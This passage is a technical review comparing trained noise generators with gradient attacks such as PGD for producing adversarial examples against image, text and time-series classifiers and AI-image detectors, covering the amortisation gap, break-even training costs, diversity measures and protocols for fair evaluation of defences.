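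On CIFAR-10 training images, PGD succeeded every time and DAGAER 92% of the time. The test-set results again lack a comparison with PGD. Bose and colleagues left it out because it can't generalise to unseen inputs, but it doesn't need to, since an attacker with gradients can run it on those inputs directly.

### Later attacks on text

Gradient attacks have since adopted the same technique of averaging embeddings. *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2021) gives every vocabulary word a score at each position in a text. The attack feeds the classifier random mixtures of embeddings weighted by those scores, and adjusts the scores with gradient steps. It then draws real words from the probabilities given by the final scores.

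With up to 100 draws per text, this method reduced the accuracy of BERT, a transformer, on IMDB from 93.0% to 3.0%, taking about 20 seconds per text. Texts optimised on GPT-2 instead cut BERT's accuracy to 8.5%, with up to 1,000 draws per text. These success rates aren't comparable with those of Bose and colleagues, whose test used a different classifier and different limits on changes. But the method shows that gradient steps can work on discrete inputs, and that a gradient attack can also produce many varied texts for one input.

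In *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers*, Roth, Jauregi Unanue and colleagues (2024) trained a paraphrasing model by reinforcement learning, using only the victim classifier's confidence as a signal and none of its gradients. On short film reviews, 48 paraphrases per text gave a success rate of 85.5%, with an average of 19.6 successful paraphrases. A word-replacement search with a similar number of queries reached 67.7%. The strongest search reached 93.9% but needed 976 queries on average to find a single success.

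The diversity of the paraphrases that Roth and colleagues sampled at random fell sharply during training, much as a generator's noise collapses. The search method that produced the most diverse paraphrases was not the most successful. In a small check on financial news, people judged that only 59% of the successful paraphrases, and 50% of those from the strongest search, kept the original's true label, so many were not valid attacks.

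Speed per input is the only advantage of trained generators that appears in every kind of data where researchers measured it. Quick retries helped on images, text and graphs, though only DAGAER tested all three. Generators are not consistently stronger, since I-FGSM was usually stronger on time series and MuMoDIG matched Tricker when both had full access to the detector. Better transfer is not a consistent advantage either, since Tricker did not transfer better to unseen detectors and GENADA did not properly test transfer.

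## What the cases share and where they differ

Every generator attack moves computation from the moment of attack to an earlier round of training. The systems differ in what the network receives, what makes its noise vary and how strong a rival they faced:

| System | Generator input | Source of diversity | Main rival | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvGAN | Image | None | PGD | Won the MNIST contest by 78 images out of 10,000 |
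| NAG | Latent code | Reward for different class probabilities | Universal noise from gradient steps | Average fooling rate of 87.1%, compared with 92.8% |
| L2L-DA | Image, gradient, latent code | Reward for pixel distance | PGD, 10 steps | Weaker than PGD on all 18 classifiers |
| ADT generators | Image, two gradients, random numbers | Reward for entropy | PGD, 20 steps | Weaker by 0.2 to 0.9 points on defended classifiers, over 9 on an undefended one |
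| Robustness-via-Synthesis | Random numbers | Random input only | PGD training | 27.5% accuracy under the Carlini and Wagner attack, compared with 46.5% |
| Meta Noise Generator | Image, latent code | Latent code only | Training on a random choice of gradient attacks | Worst-case accuracy of 43.3%, compared with 45.7% |
| ADA | Image, latent code | Reward for different attention maps | FIA | Ahead by 6.6 points on unseen ensembles |
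| LTP | Image | None | OPS | Average success of 75.1% on 13 models, compared with 91.2% |
| DAGAER | Latent code drawn from the encoded input | Latent code only | PGD | 92% success on training images, compared with 100% |
| GENADA | Time series | None | I-FGSM | Average fooling rate of 70.8% in one pass, compared with 79.9% |
| Tricker | Image | None | MuMoDIG | Similar strength on the attacked detector, weaker on unseen ones |

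### Strength and the amortisation gap

PGD solves a separate problem for each image, whereas a generator has to solve all of them with one set of weights. The loss it gives up by doing so is the amortisation gap:

gap = average over images of [ loss from noise optimised for that image − loss from the generator's noise ]

Suppose an attacker may change only one pixel, by up to 0.1. Brightening it raises the loss by 0.10 on 70% of images. On the other 30%, brightening lowers the loss by 0.10 and darkening raises it by 0.10. PGD uses the gradient to choose the direction, so it raises the loss by 0.10 on every image. A generator that can't distinguish the two kinds of image does best by always brightening, which raises the loss by 0.04 on average, 0.06 less than PGD. If the generator takes the image as input and picks the right direction 90% of the time, the average increase is 0.08, only 0.02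 less than PGD.

Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018), in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*, measured this amortisation gap in image models where a network predicts the hidden variables behind each picture. They compared the network's predictions with predictions optimised separately for each picture. Some error, which they call the approximation gap, remained even after separate optimisation because the permitted form of prediction was too simple. With simple Gaussian predictions, the amortisation gap made up 48% of the total error on MNIST, 58% on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and 72% on a simplified CIFAR-10. These figures come from the training images, so unfamiliar inputs can't explain them.

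A larger network reduced the amortisation gap on Fashion-MNIST by about a quarter. But *Amortized Inference Regularization* (2018) argues that a network with too much capacity generalises worse, so an attacker can't rely on size alone to close the gap.

The tests by Dong and colleagues allow a similar split for adversarial noise, because they optimised a Gaussian for each image and also trained a generator to predict one of the same form. The generator left accuracy 9.24 points higher than per-image optimisation did on the undefended classifier, and 0.49 to 1.30 points higher on the four defended ones. On those four, 100 steps of PGD lowered accuracy by another 0.23 to 0.57 points compared with the per-image Gaussian, and this difference is roughly the approximation gap. The split is inexact because it uses accuracy instead of loss and no search is certain to find the worst noise.

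Amos (2022), in *Tutorial on amortized optimization*, explains that a network can more easily replace a solver without evaluating the objective when the best answer is unique, changes predictably with the input, and consists of only hundreds or thousands of numbers. Adversarial noise for an ordinary ImageNet photograph has 150,528 numbers. Mądry and colleagues also found that the loss has many separate peaks of similar height, so the best noise may jump from one peak to another between two similar photographs. GENADA's time series have only 144 to 235 points, which should suit a generator better, but I-FGSM still did better on average, perhaps because the training sets were small.

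A generator that copies stored noise, as some versions of GENADA do, has particular trouble when several noises are equally good. Suppose I-FGSM raised a point by ε in half of a group of similar series and lowered it by ε in the other half. The copy with the smallest squared error would leave that point unchanged. A generator trained on the classifier's loss could choose either direction. Baronov and colleagues describe the stored attack's strength as a hard upper bound for a perfect copy, but an imperfect copy can exceed it, as one of theirs did.

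Amos calls a method semi-amortised if it still uses the objective for each new problem. L2L-DA and the ADT generators are semi-amortised because they receive loss gradients. In Amos's account, the most successful methods of this kind learn a starting point or a few settings of a standard solver. Learning the whole update rule gives more freedom but can be unstable and overfit. L2L-DA's results fit this account. Xiong and Hsieh's recurrent network is an exception because it learned the whole rule and beat ten steps of PGD, although it had only 120 weights to train.

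An attacker with access to the model can also combine the two approaches. *A Tutorial on Deep Latent Variable Models of Natural Language* (2018) suggests using the network's output as a starting point and refining it with an iterative search. Amos suggests checking the network's answers and sending only the failures to a standard solver.

On the undefended classifier in Dong and colleagues' test, the Gaussian generator used two gradients per image and failed on 9.24% of images. Running 20 steps of PGD on the failures would bring the average to about 3.8 gradients per image, compared with 20 for PGD on every image. On the PGD-trained classifier, about half the images would need PGD, so the average would be about 12. PGD can stop as soon as the label changes, which would reduce the saving in both cases.

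### Why a generator goes out of date

PGD computes its gradients on the model it is attacking. A generator that receives no gradients relies on weights trained against an earlier model, and its input contains no information about whether the target model has changed since then.

In the two-pixel example, a generator trained against the score 2x₁ − x₂ − 0.3 learns to output the noise (−0.10, 0.10). If the defender switches to a classifier with the score 2x₁ + x₂ − 1.3, the input (0.5, 0.5) still scores 0.20, but the old noise lowers the score only to 0.10, so the attack fails. PGD follows the new gradient to the noise (−0.10, −0.10), which lowers the score to −0.10. The generator needs more training to produce this noise.

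A generator that receives gradients can react to some changes in the model. But it learned to use the old model's gradients, and a new model's gradients may be larger, smaller or less reliable.

Some weaknesses remain when the model changes, so the old noise may still work. When Mopuri, Uppala and Babu retrained a classifier, their old generator did only about six points worse against it than a newly trained generator. Testing only the old generator would have overstated the defence's strength by that amount. Transfer between completely different models is less predictable. A Tricker can transfer well from one detector to another but hardly at all in reverse.

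New kinds of input can cause similar problems. Awad and colleagues found that the choice of training pictures affected how well a Tricker handled pictures from other image models. Training on pictures from VQDM, one of their five image models, gave the best results on average. An attacker who expects varied inputs should test several training sets.

### The break-even point

Training pays for itself once the time saved on each input adds up to the training time. Awad and colleagues write the break-even number as

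N = T / ( t_A − t_G ), rounded up

where T is the training time, t_A is the time the rival attack takes per input, and t_G is the time the trained generator takes. Their measurements for two detectors, with the gradient attack MIG as the rival, show how the terms interact:

| Detector | Training time | MIG, per picture | Tricker, per picture | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GramNet | 2,839 s | 0.37 s | 0.013 s | 7,956 pictures |
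| D³ | 9,578 s | 15.78 s | 0.013 s | 608 pictures |

Training a generator against D³ took more than three times as long, but the time it saved over projected gradient descent made up for the training time 13 times sooner, because gradients through D³ are so slow to compute. A generator is therefore most useful against a slow model.

Kim and colleagues published no times for ADA, but their settings allow a rough estimate, which is not a figure of theirs. They trained on 10,000 images for 100 epochs, or one million image presentations. Each presentation needs about one forward and one backward pass through the surrogate, roughly the cost of one step of a gradient attack. Their rivals took ten steps per image, so

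N ≈ 1,000,000 / 10 = 100,000 attacked images

The diversity loss compares noises from two latent codes, so each presentation may need two sets of passes, which would raise the estimate to 200,000 images. Both estimates ignore the generator's computation and the additional gradients needed for attention maps, so the break-even point is probably higher.

ADA starts to save computation after fewer images when the attack it replaces uses more gradients per image. An attack that averages 20 gradients at each of its ten steps uses 200 per image, and ADA would match its total computation after 5,000 to 10,000 images. The same range applies if an attacker wants 20 noises for each image, which would take 20 runs of a ten-step attack but only 20 passes through ADA, each needing little computation. A latent code is therefore useful in practice for generating many noises, even if it doesn't make any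 single noise stronger.

L2L-DA always takes longer than PGD at the same number of steps, because its network adds computation time and makes t_A − t_G negative.

Each time an attacker retrains a Tricker, they have to make up the training time again. Against GramNet, a Tricker's total time, including training, matches MuMoDIG's after 5,954 pictures. If the defender updates GramNet after every 5,000 pictures, an attacker who retrains from scratch each time never makes up the training time. Fine-tuning the old Tricker might take less time, but Awad and colleagues don't report testing this.

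Amos notes that learning to predict solutions often takes more computation than solving the original problems. The method is most useful when similar problems recur constantly. In one example, solving a batch of 1,024 problems from scratch took 8 seconds, while a trained network took 0.4 milliseconds, and the batches recurred at every step of a long training run. Adversarial training also poses similar problems at every step, and the ADT generators nearly halved its training time compared with PGD. The generator trains alongside the classifier, so it may be able to adapt as the classifier changes.

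### What each diversity measure misses

Researchers have measured diversity by pixel distance, distance between the classifier's features or outputs, the number of different wrong labels, and entropy. The same set of noises can score high on one measure and low on another.

Consider an image of four pixels, each with brightness 0.5, and a classifier with two features. One is the total brightness, s = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄. The other is the amount of striping, t = x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − x₄. A score of s − t − 1.85 decides between two labels, and the clean image scores 0.15. Three noises within a budget of 0.1 all make the score negative:

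- A = (−0.1, −0.1, 0, 0) darkens the first two pixels.
- B = (0, 0, −0.1, −0.1) darkens the last two.
- C = (0.1, −0.1, 0.1, −0.1) adds stripes.

A and B change none of the same pixels, so they are perpendicular, but both work by lowering the total brightness by 0.2. A defence that adds the same amount to every pixel until the total returns to 2.0 stops both, but it doesn't stop C, which leaves the total unchanged.

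| Pair | Pixel distance | Feature distance | Wrong labels | Entropy of an equal mix | Noises stopped by the defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.20 | 0 | Same | 0.69 | Both |
| A and C | 0.24 | 0.45 | Same | 0.69 | A only |

Only feature distance clearly separates the pair A and B from the pair A and C. Pixel distance is almost as large for the first pair as for the second, so L2L-DA's reward and the pixel distances in the ADT study are weak evidence of what the noises do. Entropy depends on how evenly the attacker uses the noises, not on their effects. The label count can't show the difference because this classifier has only one wrong label. With a thousand classes, the label count can instead overstate diversity, as it may with NAG.

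Feature distance depends on the model and layer the researcher chooses, so two noises may disturb different features of a surrogate but the same feature of the victim. The measure also rewards changes that don't help the attack, as NAG's diversity loss can.

A more practical measure is how much an additional noise increases the share of images on which the classifier is fooled. Suppose two noises each fool a classifier on 60% of images. If they succeed on the same images, trying both still gives 60%. If their successes are independent, trying both gives 84%, and if they never fail on the same image, it gives 100%.

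DAGAER's retries come closest to this test. Its first attempt succeeded on 81% of CIFAR-10 test images. About 5.5% of images survived 101 attempts, whereas fewer than 1% would survive three if every attempt had an independent 81% chance of success. Different codes therefore tend to fail on the same images, either because the noises exploit similar weaknesses or because some images are much harder to attack.

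### Which studies removed the diversity term

A generator with a diversity loss may do well because of its architecture, its training images or its other losses. To isolate the effect of the diversity loss, researchers have to train the same generator without it.

Kim and colleagues found that the diversity loss generally helped adversarial noise transfer to unseen classifiers. It also helped classifiers trained on ADA's noise resist noise transferred from an undefended classifier.

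Dong and colleagues also tried an entropy weight of zero. With the Gaussian generator, larger weights generally made the classifier more robust, until the weight became too large. They also reported a gain from the entropy term with the per-image Gaussian.

Other results leave the question open. Mopuri and colleagues tested NAG, Xiong and Hsieh tested L2L-DA, and Wang and colleagues benchmarked ADA, but none of them tested a version without the diversity loss. DAGAER, the Meta Noise Generator and Hayes and Danezis's universal generator have no diversity loss, so their results concern random inputs alone.

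A cleaner experiment would train three versions of one generator: with a fixed code, with random codes but no diversity loss, and with random codes and the loss. Comparing the first two would show the effect of random codes, and comparing the last two would show the effect of the diversity loss. Hayes and Danezis made the first comparison and found little difference, but they didn't count repeated attempts on the same image, where variety should help most.

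### Conditions for a fair comparison

**Equal computation.** Kim and colleagues tested ADA on 1,000 images. The ten-step attacks they compared it with used at least 10,000 gradients in total, while training ADA took roughly one to two million by the estimate above. With that much computation, a gradient attack could have used 1,000 to 2,000 gradients per image. Using them for more steps of plain I-FGSM would not help, because its transfer tends to get worse with more steps. It would be better to average gradients over nearby points or transformed images.

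Comparing the methods at equal total computing time doesn't suit every purpose, because an attacker with millions of images can ignore the time spent training the generator. A study can cover attackers with many images and those with few by reporting training time and time per image separately, measured on the same hardware. It should also report how many images were used to train the generator, because an attacker using projected gradient descent could use those images to improve the surrogate model.

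A comparison between a noise generator and PGD should give both attacks the same number of tries and show how success grows with that number. An attack that succeeds on half of its independent tries will succeed at least once in five tries on 97% of images. That would look better than a single run of PGD with 80% success, even if five varied runs of PGD would do better still. Trying several noises on an unseen victim model also means querying it several times, so a strict transfer test should allow only one try.

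With full access to a classifier, the generator should be compared with AutoAttack or an attack at least as strong, using varied starting points or target classes. For transfer, it should be compared with one of the current leaders, such as OPS, instead of MI-FGSM. The generator and the gradient attack also need the same surrogate, noise budget and victim models. For the widely used ResNet models, Wang and colleagues recommend the newer pretrained weights, which are more robust because of stronger data augmentation. Success against the older weights may not carry over to the newer ones.

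**Retraining against each defence.** When an attack has full access to a classifier, the generator should be trained on that classifier, just as PGD computes fresh gradients from it. Training can fail by chance, so a weak attack from one run is poor evidence that a defence works. Training several generators and choosing the best one on separate images would make the test more reliable.
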